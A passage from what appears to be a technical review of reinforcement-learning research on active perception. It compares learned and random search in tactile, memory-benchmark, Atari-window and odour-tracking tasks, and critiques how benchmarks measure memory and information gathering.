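Reusing old touches creates a difficulty, because the reward depends on how well the agent could interpret them at the time. Suppose that early in training the sensor happens to touch the open jaw of the wrench. The predictor has not yet learned what a jaw feels like, so its guess is poor and the reward is low. If the replay buffer kept this number, the Q-network would go on learning that touching the jaw is useless, long after the predictor had learned to use it. APPLE therefore stores the observations and the true answer, and recalculates the loss with the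 current predictor whenever it reuses a touch. The Q-network learns to match

rₜ − ℓ(y*ₜ, current prediction from o₀ … oₜ) + γ Q(o₀ … oₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)

where o₀ … oₜ are the observations up to step t. As the predictor improves, the estimated value of informative touches rises with it.

Schneider and colleagues also tried training without the true answers, treating the prediction as one more action that the agent had to learn from reward alone. Even on CircleSquare, training became slow and unstable, and the SAC version only briefly reached 80%. In another variant, the agent had to stay near squares and away from circles. CrossQ did much better when it also learned to predict the shape than when it received only the reward for its position. SAC learned nothing useful in this variant. Both versions still learned CircleSquare when only the last prediction in an episode counted, so the prediction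 loss was less critical at intermediate steps.

### What the agents gained by choosing

The random searcher in these experiments moves at random but trains the same predictor on what it observes, so it provides the trained floor that the 2016 comparisons may have lacked. Schneider and colleagues trained every agent five times from different random starting points (seeds) and averaged the results. A known-state agent would make no errors because the hidden state includes the answer. The last column below therefore uses a perfect score as the ceiling, which is stricter than the ceiling set by the whole-image networks of 2016, since those networks made some mistakes.

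| Task | Random searcher | APPLE-SAC | APPLE-CrossQ | Share of the gap closed by the better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircleSquare, final accuracy | 68% | 97% | 96% | 91% |
| TactileMNIST, final accuracy | 74% | 87% | 89% | 58% |
| CIFAR10, final accuracy | 67% | 76% | 73% | 27% |
| TactileMNISTVolume, final error | 1.07 cm³ | 0.99 cm³ | 1.05 cm³ | 7% |

CIFAR10 is an ap_gym task in which the agent sorts small photographs into ten classes.

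The high score on CircleSquare depends on the shading. A fixed grid search reached only 73%. Assuming that a searcher recognises the shape whenever it finds it and guesses otherwise, we can estimate from the accuracies that the random searcher found the shape in 36% of episodes and the grid search in 46%. Sixteen steps are too few to cover the image, so a good agent has to follow the shading to the shape. This is easier than deciding where to look without such a cue, as in TactileMNIST.

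The trained agents' advantage in estimating volume was mostly speed. Their errors, averaged over all the predictions in an episode, were 1.10 and 1.16 cm³, compared with 1.28 cm³ for the random searcher, whose error was nearly as low as theirs by the end. Schneider and colleagues point out that estimating a shape's volume takes much more complete information than identifying the shape. An agent that has to feel most of the digit has less to gain from choosing the order of its touches. They also note that they had not tuned either method for this kind of task.

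### The sweep and the slide

Toolbox produced the clearest search strategy. A touch on the wrench's handle shows roughly where the handle is, but not where along it the sensor has landed or which end has the open jaw. An agent that found the handle and guessed the direction would be right half the time and wrong by 180 degrees otherwise, so its average error would be 90 degrees, the same as for a blind guess.

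APPLE-CrossQ learned to sweep the sensor around the plate in a circle until it hit the wrench, then slide along the handle. In one illustrated episode, it began by predicting that the wrench was in the middle of the plate, which keeps the expected error low when nothing is known. After finding the handle, it guessed the wrong direction, but corrected the guess as soon as the sensor reached the open jaw. APPLE-CrossQ's final error averaged 1.9 cm and 13 degrees, while APPLE-SAC and the random searcher were far less accurate. The strategies on the digit tasks were harder to interpret. The agents usually moved to the centre of the plate and followed an edge for a while, but many of their last touches formed no recognisable pattern.

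In a 2026 revision of *Tactile MNIST*, Schneider and colleagues report weaker results for APPLE-CrossQ on Toolbox. After 5 million training steps, its average error was 3.4 cm and 63 degrees, and it had learned the sweep with only some seeds. The average error was 3.8 cm and 85 degrees for APPLE-SAC, and 4.5 cm and 90 degrees for the random searcher. In repeat runs of 10 million steps, APPLE-SAC learned an effective strategy with every seed, but APPLE-CrossQ did not improve. In the original *APPLE* experiments, also 10 million steps long, CrossQ had succeeded and SAC had failed.

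The extra training does not explain SAC's success, because its error had already fallen to 2.3 cm and 26 degrees halfway through the longer runs. Some training settings, including how often the agent learns from each stored touch, change over a run according to its planned length, so the longer runs differed from the start. Whether the agent learned to search evidently depended on details that have little to do with searching. The original result shows that APPLE can learn to sweep and slide, but not that it does so reliably.

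On several other tasks, learning where to touch made no clear difference. In Starstruck, trained and random agents reached 35% and 37% accuracy, respectively, while blind guessing gives 33%. Stars are easy to tell from circles and squares, so the difficulty lies in covering the plate systematically and keeping count. Even a random agent should sometimes feel two different stars and rule out the answer "one", so the predictor had probably not learned to count either. If so, better touches would have gone unrewarded. No trained agent clearly beat random touching on PrimitiveGeometries or in estimating the volumes of industrial parts.

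### A task that random touches could solve

*Learning efficient haptic shape exploration with a rigid tactile sensor array* (Fleer, Moringen and colleagues, 2020) had earlier adapted RAM to touch. Its Haptic Attention Model (HAM) had to identify one of four simulated blocks from the Modular Haptic Stimulus Board (MHSB), a set of shapes for studying touch. For each touch, HAM chose a position along one axis and an angle, then pressed a flat array of 16 by 16 pressure cells against the block. A recurrent network combined the readings, and REINFORCE trained the choice of where to press.

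With ten touches, HAM identified 99.4% of the blocks. But the same network did just as well when it pressed at random, and the learned choices helped only on a tighter budget:

| Touches | Learned positions | Random positions | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 54.7% | 0 |
| 2 | 83.1% | 75.3% | 32% |
| 3 | 91.0% | 85.8% | 37% |
| 4 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 30% |
| 6 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 21% |
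| 10 | 99.4% | 99.5% | 0 |

The first touch was random for both, and the shares are again calculated with an assumed ceiling of 100%. Identifying objects from ten touches did not require much memory either. A version of HAM without a recurrent network scored 99.7% when Fleer and colleagues averaged its ten separate predictions.

Schneider and colleagues used the ten-touch version to compare HAM with APPLE. HAM reached 68% after a million training steps and took several million to master the task. All of their own agents, including the random searcher, approached 100% after about 250,000 steps. They attribute this to the recorded data used for the task's readings. Position and angle could each take only 41 values, so each block could produce only 41 × 41 = 1,681 distinct observations. An agent could memorise all of them and then recognise a block from a few touches anywhere.

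Memorisation may not be the whole explanation. Fleer and colleagues also describe a finer grid of 201 by 201 (40,401 readings per block), and random touches worked just as well there. Their sensor was nearly as large as the blocks, 64 square centimetres compared with 81. In either case, a benchmark designer should check how well a trained random searcher performs with the full budget of touches. MHSB's ten touches made searching unnecessary, whereas a limit of two to four would have made it a reasonable test of search. A designer should also test on objects the agent has not met in training. The test version of TactileMNIST uses 1,000 new digits, so the agent cannot simply recall stored readings.

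### Do these tasks need off-policy learning?

HAM never did better than guessing on CircleSquare, even after 10 million steps and extensive tuning. Schneider and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods are unsuited to active perception, in which an agent chooses its own observations. They argue that a predictor benefits from seeing the same data many times, which only off-policy methods allow.

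Two agents were trained with PPO so that the effect of the learning method could be separated from that of the network. The agent with HAM's recurrent network reached 72% on CircleSquare after 10 million steps, and the one with APPLE's transformer reached 79%. APPLE-CrossQ reached 96% within 250,000 steps. The PPO runs took about a quarter of the computing time for the same number of steps, which is far too small a saving to offset the 40-fold difference in steps.

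This is good evidence that reusing data saves a lot of training, but weaker evidence that on-policy methods are unsuitable in principle, because both PPO agents learned something. The choice of on-policy method also matters, since HAM and the first PPO agent were both on-policy and used the same type of network, yet one scored 50% and the other 72%.

An on-policy method has since worked on a real robot, though it relied heavily on human demonstrations. In *TACTFUL*, Kamtikar, Kim and colleagues (2026) used PPO to train a five-fingered hand with 1,062 pressure sensors to find a particular object in a bin of three without a camera. The policy first learned to imitate 5,311 demonstrations in which people steered the hand, and PPO then trained it for only ten episodes of up to 2,000 steps each.

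In 36 trials, the hand found and identified the right object 28 times. A policy trained by PPO without the demonstrations succeeded 25 times, imitation alone 19 times, and a hand-written search routine 16 times. With so few trials, the difference between 28 and 25 could easily be chance, so PPO may not have needed the demonstrations. It did need other help. The reward had separate terms for touching new surface, entering new parts of the bin and reconstructing the object accurately, and leaving out any one of them reduced the success rate to between 33% and 50%. The success rate was 34% without a pretrained network that filled in the parts of the object the hand had not touched. During training, the network that estimated future reward also received the target's approximate location. Kamtikar and colleagues tested neither an off-policy method nor a random searcher, so their results cannot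 show whether on-policy or off-policy learning is better, or how much choosing where to touch contributed.

### From simulated touches to real ones, and to new tasks

APPLE's agents trained entirely in simulation, for up to 10 million steps. To test whether their learning carries over to real sensor readings, Schneider and colleagues 3D-printed 600 digits and had a robot arm touch each one 256 times. These 153,600 touches are only about 3% of the number in a 5-million-step training run. The researchers replayed the recorded touches to test the agents, rather than to train them. At each step, the agent chooses a position and receives whichever of the next 16 recorded touches is closest to it.

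An APPLE-SAC agent trained on ordinary simulated images was right 83% of the time in simulation but only 12% on real touches, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers then trained a network on real recordings to translate simulated depth maps into realistic sensor images and back. They also added the faint marks seen in real images to the simulated ones, and varied the shape of the simulated contacts. With these changes, the agent scored 78% in simulation and 66% on real touches, but the latter fell to 32% without the added marks. These results reflect how well the agent interprets touches at least as much as how well it searches, because it could choose only among recorded touches and the researchers did not compare it with an agent that chose at random.

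The researchers did not test whether an agent that had learned one kind of task, such as searching a plate for a wrench, could do another, such as searching it for stars. The digits in the tests are new, but Toolbox uses the same wrench in every episode and changes only where it lies. The researchers trained a new agent for each task. They tuned the training settings on CircleSquare and TactileMNIST and reused them for the other tasks, with mixed success.

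## Checking that a benchmark tests what it claims to

The MHSB task failed as a test because random touches were enough to solve it. A benchmark can also fail because the information it hides makes no difference to the score. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, propose a check for this second kind of failure. They used it to select the tasks in their suite, POBAX (Partially Observable Benchmarks in JAX, a programming library).

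An environment is memory improvable if an agent with more information about the state scores higher than an otherwise similar agent with less. The usual way to check is to train an agent without memory twice, once on the ordinary observations and once on fuller ones. An agent that remembers well should beat the first score and approach the second. If the two scores are equal, the missing information does not help the agent, so there is little reason to expect that remembering it would. A new memory system might still raise the score on such a task, but probably for another reason, such as a larger network or better-tuned training.

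### Battleship at three levels of observability

Tao and colleagues illustrate the idea with a one-player game of Battleship on a 5-by-5 board, in which the agent fires at squares until it has hit every part of every ship. At the lowest level of observability, the agent sees only whether its last shot hit. At the middle level, it sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. At the highest level, it also sees the ships.

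Suppose, to simplify, that the board has 25 squares and hides a single ship one square long. An agent that sees only the last result and remembers nothing can do no better than fire at random, sometimes repeating squares, and it needs 25 shots on average. An agent that sees the grid of past shots never repeats a square and needs 13 on average. An agent that sees the ship needs one. Remembering past shots therefore saves 12 shots on average. The remaining difference, between 13 shots and one, comes from not knowing where the ship is, and memory cannot reduce it.

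The grid contains everything an agent with perfect memory could have retained, so the correct belief about the ships is the same whether the agent reads the grid or remembers its shots. The score with the grid is therefore the fair target. The score with visible ships is an upper bound that agents usually can't reach, like the reward of 10 for an agent that knows where the tiger is.

POBAX uses a 10-by-10 board with ships of 5, 4, 3 and 2 squares. Each shot subtracts 1 point and finishing the game adds 100. An agent that saw the ships would need 14 shots and score 86, while firing at random takes about 94 shots and scores about 6. Tao and colleagues set their ceiling at the average score of a program that picks its shots from a computed belief about the ships, a policy they describe as optimal.

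Two details make this version easier to play without memory. The game forbids repeat shots, so the agent does not need to remember which squares to avoid. The observation also includes the position of the last shot, so an agent without memory can fire next to a hit it has just made. An agent with memory gains only the pattern of earlier hits and misses.

### When less information brings a higher score

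The condition "everything else roughly equal" is hard to meet. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated walking robots and hid either the positions or the velocities of the robots' bodies and joints. In most cases, a recurrent agent with the masked inputs scored higher than a memoryless agent with the full state. This happened, for example, with the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker when the recurrent agent saw only positions.

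Hiding velocities removes little information, because two successive positions are enough to estimate a velocity. Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023) estimate in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* that the best policy for position-only tasks needs a memory of two steps. The recurrent agent therefore had little to remember, and its network apparently improved performance in some other way. A researcher who looked only at the masked task would have credited the improvement to memory.

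Training settings also affect scores. RL programs usually run many copies of an environment in parallel and update the agent after collecting a batch of experience from all of them. In one of the suite's mazes, 256 copies generally gave better results than 64 for the same total number of steps. At the suite's default of 128 steps per copy between updates, 10 million steps allow about 1,220 updates with 64 copies and about 305 with 256, each using a batch four times as large. On Walker with only velocities visible, widening the network's layers from 32 to 64 units raised the score, and widening them to 256 raised it again by a smaller amount.

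Training settings may explain a disagreement about whether memory helps agents play Battleship. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 memory systems on 15 partially observed environments, and its results suggested that memory did not help in games like Battleship. Tao and colleagues found that it did. They attribute such differences to tuning, since many earlier researchers had used the default settings.

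POBAX recommends settings for each task, but its own comparisons don't always use the same type of network for both agents. In RockSample, a task in which a rover looks for valuable rocks, the floor agent has no memory, while the ceiling agent, which gets fuller observations, is recurrent. Tao and colleagues chose a recurrent network for the ceiling agent because it learned better even with those observations. The performance gap between the two agents therefore reflects both the extra information and the different network.

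Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, offer a way to separate the two. Each of their ten games comes in a fully observed and a partially observed version with the same rules and the same image size. They run the memory agent on both versions and an agent without memory on the fully observed one. The Observability Gap is how much the memory agent loses when part of the state disappears. The Memory Bias is how much adding the memory changes the score when nothing is hidden. It follows that

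partially observed score = memoryless score with full view + Memory Bias − Observability Gap

Two of the seven memory systems had almost the same partially observed scores, 0.469 and 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1. One had an Observability Gap 0.090 smaller than the other's, so it was better at recovering hidden information, but its Memory Bias was 0.091 lower, which cancelled the advantage. Memory Bias was negative for every system, meaning that adding memory made fully observed games harder to learn, whereas on Ant and Walker the recurrent network seems to have helped. A researcher therefore cannot assume in advance whether this confounder will raise or lower scores.

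Even a true memory gap does not show that the agent must *learn* what to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) left the recurrent part of an agent at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. On 18 POPGym settings, one frozen network scored 0.464, compared with 0.458 for its trained version. On masked robot control, it scored 791.8, compared with 831.9. Another type of network kept only 89% of its trained POPGym score when frozen. They did not test POBAX, whose designers say that it requires memory that is hard to learn. Running a frozen network on POBAX would be a simple way to check that claim.

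### What POBAX hides, and how agents did

Tao and colleagues distinguish eight common kinds of partial observability:

- noisy state features, such as a position reading with random error
- visual occlusion, where objects or distance block the view
- object uncertainty and tracking, where the agent must work out and remember the condition of objects
- spatial uncertainty, where the agent must find its own position or build a map
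- moment features, where it sees positions without velocities or the reverse
- unknown opposition, where it does not know another agent's policy
- episode nonstationarity, where parts of the environment change between episodes
- needle in a haystack, where it must memorise an arbitrary sequence, such as a shuffled deck of cards.

The suite's tasks cover five of these. Tao and colleagues leave opponents to multi-agent benchmarks and omit the haystack tasks because they test only memory length. They also doubt that added noise provides a useful signal, since agents without memory already do well on some noisy tasks.

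| POBAX task | What the agent does not see | Can it choose what to observe? |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze | Which way to turn, after the first square | No |
| RockSample | Which rocks are good | Yes, by checking rocks |
| Battleship | The ships and all but the last shot | Yes, by choosing where to fire |
| Masked Walker and HalfCheetah | Positions | Hardly |
| DeepMind Lab mazes | Everything outside a 2-by-3 patch in front of it | Yes, by moving and turning |
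| Ant and HalfCheetah from images | Velocities and hidden limbs | Hardly |
| No-inventory Crafter | What it is carrying and what is off screen | Partly, by moving |

They tested three algorithms built on PPO. The first uses a recurrent network, and the second uses a transformer that also stores earlier internal states. The third adds a training signal called the λ-discrepancy to the recurrent agent. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, define the λ-discrepancy as the difference between two estimates of future reward. One can rely more on the rewards the agent received, and the other more on the estimated value of the next observation. They prove that the difference is zero when the agent sees the full state and almost always nonzero for a broad class of partially observed problems. Training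 the memory to shrink the difference encourages it to retain information that the observations leave out.

In every POBAX task, all three algorithms scored above the memoryless floor and below the ceiling, averaged over 30 runs. Tao and colleagues published these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. They dropped a third, larger maze because it was too hard for all three algorithms. In that maze, an agent must work out its position and reach a single distant reward, so it may fail before its memory matters.

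*Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp, 2026) reports results from a rerun of seven of the tasks, with five runs each. On RockSample, the recurrent agent and the λ-discrepancy agent both levelled off at a return of about 12. The rover earns 10 for leaving the grid, 10 for each good rock it samples and −10 for each bad one. Before discounting, 12 is barely more than the 10 it would earn by ignoring the rocks and driving out. If half of the 11 rocks in the smaller version are good, collecting all the good ones and leaving would earn about 65. A recurrent network designed to keep old information from fading reached about twice the baselines' return on the smaller version.

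Part of that advantage may come from tuning. Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tuned the settings for their new networks and took the baselines' settings from POBAX. But the learning rate they list for the recurrent baseline on RockSample is ten times the one in Tao and colleagues' paper. They also could not reproduce the published results on Crafter, where their runs were a fifth as long as the published ones.

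RockSample's ceiling is also flawed, because the ceiling agent's supposedly perfect record keeps only the latest reading for each rock. The rover can check a rock from anywhere, with an accuracy that falls from 100% beside the rock to 75% at the greatest distance. Suppose three checks of one rock from the greatest distance come back good, good and bad. The probability that the rock is good is then 0.75, but the record contains only "bad", which on its own implies 0.25. An agent that remembered all three readings could beat this ceiling. This may be one reason the ceiling agent did better with a recurrent network, which can retain earlier readings.

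### A task can need memory without needing search

T-Maze is the clearest example of a benchmark that tests memory but not information gathering. The first square of a corridor shows whether the reward lies up or down at the far end, and the agent must remember this until it reaches the junction. The correct turn earns 4 and the wrong one −0.1. With a corridor of length 10 and a discount of 0.99, an agent that remembers the cue earns 4 × 0.99¹¹, or 3.58, and one that guesses averages 1.75. The task is therefore memory improvable, but the agent never has to search for the cue, because it receives the cue at the start whatever it does.

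Ni and colleagues built two mazes that differ only in how the agent gets a cue. In Passive T-Maze the agent receives the cue at the start, while in Active T-Maze it must first fetch it. Both require a memory as long as the episode. A good action is rewarded immediately in the passive maze, but in the active maze the benefit of fetching the cue appears only at the end. Transformers learned to use a cue from 1,500 steps earlier, but they did not improve long-term credit assignment. An agent can therefore have an excellent memory and still fail to learn to fetch the cue.

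The same distinction applies to the single-square ship. Memory saves 12 shots, but every order of firing is equally good, so a random searcher that never repeats a square also needs 13. The order matters for longer ships, because a hit shows that the neighbouring squares are worth trying.

A benchmark for search therefore also needs to show a performance gap between a trained searcher and one that searches at random but has learned to remember and interpret what it finds. In RockSample, the random searcher would check rocks at random but learn which ones to sample. In Battleship, where looking and acting are the same move, it would fire at random and score about 6. In T-Maze, the gap would be zero. POBAX includes no such control, so its results show that agents benefit from memory but not how much they gain by choosing what to observe.

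### Mask Atari

Shao, Kong and colleagues designed an earlier benchmark around that choice in *Mask Atari for Deep Reinforcement Learning as POMDP Benchmarks* (2022). They covered the screen of Atari video games except for a movable window, typically 100 pixels square on a screen of 210 by 160. At each step, the agent chooses both a game action and a direction to move the window. They trained a recurrent agent and a non-recurrent one, which saw the last four frames, for 10 million steps on each of ten games. The last column below shows how much of the recurrent agent's advantage over random play remained when it could see only the window.

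| Game | Recurrent, whole screen | Recurrent, window | Non-recurrent, window | Random play | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,943 | 2,174 | 1,888 | 210 | 72% |
| Asteroids | 1,786 | 1,452 | 1,362 | 719 | 69% |
| BeamRider | 5,215 | 454 | 445 | 364 | 2% |
| Qbert | 5,173 | 187 | 549 | 164 | 0.5% |
| Breakout | 369 | 0.9 | 119 | 1.7 | None |

In BeamRider, enemy ships fire from about 100 pixels away, so an agent that keeps its viewing window on its own ship sees the bullets but not the enemies. When Shao and colleagues enlarged the window to 130 pixels, enough to show both, the score rose from 427 to 1,498. The agent had evidently not learned to look back and forth. Recurrence did not reliably help, since the non-recurrent agent did better than the recurrent one with the window in five of the ten games.

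Asteroids has the problem that Tao and colleagues later described. The recurrent agent's window scores in the table match those Shao and colleagues give elsewhere for a slow window, which moves 10 pixels per frame. When the window moved 50 pixels per frame, the agent scored 1,990 with the 100-pixel window and 2,522 with the 130-pixel one, both higher than the 1,786 it scored with the whole screen. Seeing less cannot in principle make the game easier, so something other than missing information was limiting the agent when it saw the whole screen.

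Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding the agent for looking, with one bonus for seeing images unlike recent ones and another for covering new parts of the screen. Both sped up learning but led to worse final policies, perhaps because the agent earned the bonus for a new part of the screen whether or not that part mattered for the game. The random scores in their comparison come from random play. They did not train an agent to play while the window moved at random or stayed still, so even where the windowed agents did well, it is unclear whether they had learned where to look.

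## Comparing learned search with the best possible search

Mask Atari doesn't estimate how well a player could do if it always put its window in the right place. Two other tasks come closer to providing such an estimate. When an agent tracks an odour through turbulent air, a program can calculate the agent's belief about the source's location exactly and find the source in close to the fewest steps possible. In a version of Battleship where players can ask questions, information theory limits how much a player can learn from one answer.

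### Tracking an odour in turbulent air

In still air, a smell gets steadily stronger towards its source, so an animal can follow the gradient to it. Turbulence breaks the smell into patches separated by clean air. An insect tens of metres downwind may detect nothing for tens of seconds, and the patch it then meets gives little indication of the source's direction. Vergassola and colleagues formulated this as a search problem in 2007, and *Searching for a source without gradients* (Loisy and Eloy, 2022) restated it as a POMDP.

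The source sits in one hidden cell of a grid. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring cell. If the source is there, the search ends. Otherwise the agent sniffs and detects a random number of odour particles, or hits. The number follows a Poisson distribution whose mean μ falls with the distance d to the source. On a two-dimensional grid without wind,

μ(d) = RΔt × K₀(d/λ) / ln(2λ/Δx)

Here RΔt is the number of particles the source emits during one sniff, λ is the typical distance a particle travels before it disappears, and Δx is the width of a cell. K₀ is a standard function that falls off roughly exponentially at large distances. If RΔt is 1 and λ is one cell, the agent has a 46% chance of at least one hit when it is one cell from the source, 15% at two cells and 5% at three.

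The agent has this formula and a full record of its search, so it can compute the exact belief with Bayes' rule. Suppose the source is equally likely to be one or three cells away. A sniff with a hit raises the probability that it is one cell away to 0.90, and a sniff without a hit lowers it to 0.36. Every search begins with a hit, which shows that there is a source nearby.

Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the best policy is the one with the lowest expected number of steps. Nobody can compute it exactly, because even on a 10-by-10 grid, the beliefs that could arise within 100 steps outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. But its expected number of steps is easy to bound. It is at least that of a known-state agent, which walks straight to the source, and at most that of an agent with no sense of smell that spirals outward from its starting point until it has visited every cell.

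Every policy in these comparisons receives the same exact belief, so none has to learn to remember or interpret its observations. Differences in search time therefore come entirely from where the agent goes.

### Infotaxis

In infotaxis, Vergassola and colleagues' solution, the agent always makes the move with the greatest expected information gain. Hits are more frequent near the source, so the agent learns faster there, and moves that maximise information tend to bring it closer.

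Loisy and Eloy tested infotaxis on grids of one to four dimensions. In almost every setting, fewer than 0.1% of its searches failed to find the source. Simpler rules, such as heading for the most likely cell or minimising the expected distance to the source, typically failed in more than 1% of searches and sometimes in more than 10%, often because the agent got caught in a loop. *Policy heterogeneity improves collective olfactory search in 3-D turbulence* (2025) explains that a greedy searcher ignores how uncertain or misleading its detections may be, so they can draw it into the wrong region.

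Infotaxis is reliable, but it can lose time by gathering more information than the agent needs. Suppose the agent has narrowed the source down to two neighbouring cells, ten and eleven steps due north. Finding out which one it is would save no time, since the agent passes through the nearer cell on its way to the farther one. But infotaxis scores each move by how much it would reduce uncertainty about the source's location, and getting closer doesn't improve the score. In the extreme case, the hits reveal the exact location from a distance. The entropy is then zero wherever the agent goes, so moves towards the source score no better than any others. Loisy and Eloy saw agents get lost in this way when the source was strong and the search area small.

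The best policy has a similar form. If v(b) is the lowest expected number of steps remaining from belief b, then

v(b) = minₐ Σ Pr(b′ | b, a) × [1 + v(b′)]

where the sum runs over the beliefs b′ that could follow move a. The best move is the one that achieves this minimum. Infotaxis chooses moves in the same way but uses the entropy of b′ in place of v(b′). It would be optimal if the remaining time rose in a straight line with entropy, which it does not.

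Planning further ahead to gather information helps only partly. When Loisy and Eloy extended infotaxis to plan several moves ahead, search times in the one-dimensional tests fell by 7% to 40%. In two dimensions, they fell by 3% on a small problem and 11% on a larger one, but planning five steps ahead on the small problem was worse than planning one step ahead.

A better remedy was to add distance to the calculation. Their space-aware infotaxis estimates the remaining time as

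D + 2^(H − 1) − 1/2

where D is the average distance to the source under the current belief and H is the entropy in bits. An entropy of H bits corresponds to 2^H equally likely cells, and the terms after D give the average number of steps needed to check that many cells one by one. With eight equally likely cells at an average distance of 4, the estimate is 4 + 3.5 = 7.5 steps. If the agent knows that the source is 10 steps away, the estimate is 10, and it falls by one with every step in the right direction. The agent picks the move that gives the lowest expected logarithm of this estimate.

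### How close deep RL came

Loisy and Eloy also trained a neural network to predict v(b). Training reduced the difference between the two sides of the equation above on beliefs the agent reached in its own searches. Since the agent knows the probability of every observation, the training program could average over all possible outcomes of a move instead of relying on the one that happened. Training started from random weights and did not use infotaxis. They enlarged the network until the results stopped improving, which suggests but does not prove that the final policy was close to optimal.

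Deep RL cut the average search time by 20–50% in one dimension and 5–15% in two compared with infotaxis, and it failed in fewer than one search in a million. Space-aware infotaxis did almost as well in the same tests without any training. In one dimension, infotaxis loses time when there are no hits after the first, because it goes to one end of the line and then all the way to the other. The trained agent instead goes back and forth, a little further each time, so it checks the nearby cells on both sides first.

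Loisy and Eloy conclude that infotaxis gets closer to the optimum as the number of dimensions rises. They argue that a larger space has more uncertainty, so reducing it remains the right priority for more of the search. The evidence is weaker for three dimensions because they did not train a network for that case. Space-aware infotaxis saved only 2–3% there, but the best possible policy might save more.

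*Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP* (Loisy and Heinonen, 2023) compares deep RL with two standard POMDP solvers, Perseus and Sarsop. These solvers calculate values for a large sample of beliefs and use them to estimate the values of other beliefs. The table gives search times for the best policy found in each setting.

| Setting | Grid | Mean steps | Steps needed to find 99% of sources | Mean hits per search | Deep RL against the solvers |
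|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wind, small area | 19 × 19 | 13.2 | 79 | 1.7 | Better |
| No wind, large area | 53 × 53 | 34 | 152 | 10 | Better |
| Wind, occasional hits | 81 × 41 | 63 | 274 | 6 | Better |
| Wind, almost no hits | 81 × 41 | 217 | 1,331 | 1.6 | Worse |

In the first three settings, deep RL and both solvers had negligible failure rates, and space-aware infotaxis came close to the best result. In the last setting, deep RL did worse than even ordinary infotaxis. Loisy and Heinonen suspect the cause was the way the agent explored during training, which was to make occasional random moves. Such moves rarely produce a long, systematic search, so the agent may never have discovered that one would work.

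Training the network took up to several days, while Sarsop needed a couple of hours. Once trained, the network chose its moves about ten times faster than Sarsop's policy, which is an advantage on a robot with a small computer.

### When the agent is wrong about the air

All these agents had an exact model of how odour spreads. Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal policies for Bayesian olfactory search in turbulent flows*, tested what happens when the model is wrong. They used Perseus to compute a near-optimal policy for a steady wind, then changed the flow without updating the agent's model. In the more turbulent version, odour spread twice as readily and the wind was half as strong. In the less turbulent version, both changes were reversed.

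The agent started 49 steps from the source. The table shows how many steps each policy took on average beyond the 49 needed by an agent that knows the state.

| Policy | Correct model | Air more turbulent than believed | Air less turbulent than believed | Failures in more turbulent air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perseus | 39 | 349 | 91 | 2.6% |
| Space-aware infotaxis | 44 | 179 | 80 | 0 |
| Infotaxis | 76 | 175 | 120 | 0.01% |
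| Thompson sampling | 77 | 262 | 105 | 0 |
| QMDP | 98 | 1,852 | 231 | 0.9% |

Thompson sampling picks a possible source location at random from the belief, heads for it for ten steps, then picks again. QMDP chooses each move as if the agent were about to learn where the source is, which is the known-state shortcut that fails on the Tiger problem.

With the correct model, the near-optimal Perseus policy needed 88 steps in total, 29% fewer than the roughly 125 infotaxis needed. When the air was more turbulent than the model assumed, the Perseus policy took twice as many extra steps as infotaxis and failed far more often. Infotaxis was more cautious, which made it slower but protected it when its belief was wrong. Air less turbulent than assumed hurt performance much less, so Heinonen and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure should overestimate turbulence rather than underestimate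 it.

All these policies also treat each sniff as independent evidence, but real odour travels in clumps, so one hit makes another more likely. Suppose a hit favours one location over another by 9 to 1. Three independent hits would favour it by 729 to 1, but three hits from the same patch of odour provide little more evidence than one. An agent that treats them as independent quickly becomes far too confident.

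Heinonen, Biferale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Bayesian olfactory search in realistic turbulent flows*, measured the effect by simulating a turbulent flow and tracking the particles it carried. In strong wind, the near-optimal policy from Sarsop generally still beat every version of space-aware infotaxis. Without wind, it lost to the best version at all five correlation strengths tested, and in three of them the best version was pure infotaxis, which ignores distance. This reverses the earlier result for still air, where adding distance had brought infotaxis close to the optimum. Clumping is strongest when no wind carries the patches away, and a policy that heads straight for the most likely location is then relying on an unreliable belief.

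Failures rose when the agent sniffed several times per move, because repeated sniffs of one patch concentrated its belief in the wrong place. When the hits were made artificially independent, extra sniffs always helped. Heinonen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the time a stationary agent needs to locate the source. If each sniff has a positive correlation ρ with the one before, this limit grows by a factor of (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 triples it.

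Telling the agent how successive sniffs are correlated typically shortened search times by 5–15%, which was not enough to match infotaxis in windless air. Correlation sometimes hurt performance, but in strong wind agents often found the source faster with correlated hits than with independent ones, apparently because the plume's shape kept them near its centre line.

These robustness tests used planners, not deep RL, but a network trained to be optimal under the same wrong model might well share their weakness. Training directly in realistic turbulence is one way to avoid this. Piro, Carbone and colleagues (2026), in *Smart strategies to navigate turbulent odor plumes reorienting to local wind*, trained a policy by RL in simulated flows where the local wind fluctuates and the agent has to estimate its direction from recent readings. In a mild average wind, the policy beat cast-and-surge however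 long the agent's memory of the wind was. Cast-and-surge is a rule modelled on insects that fly upwind after detecting a scent and zigzag across the wind when they lose it. With no average wind, a memory of intermediate length worked best. Cast-and-surge does not keep a belief about the source, so beating it is a weaker result than matching a near-optimal search.

*Olfactory pursuit* (2026) extends infotaxis to moving sources and combines it with greedy pursuit. It also adds a minimal baseline that the earlier comparisons lacked, a random searcher that cannot smell. This searcher tends to keep going in the same direction, and the strength of that tendency is tuned to make its average search as short as possible.

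### Asking or shooting in Battleship

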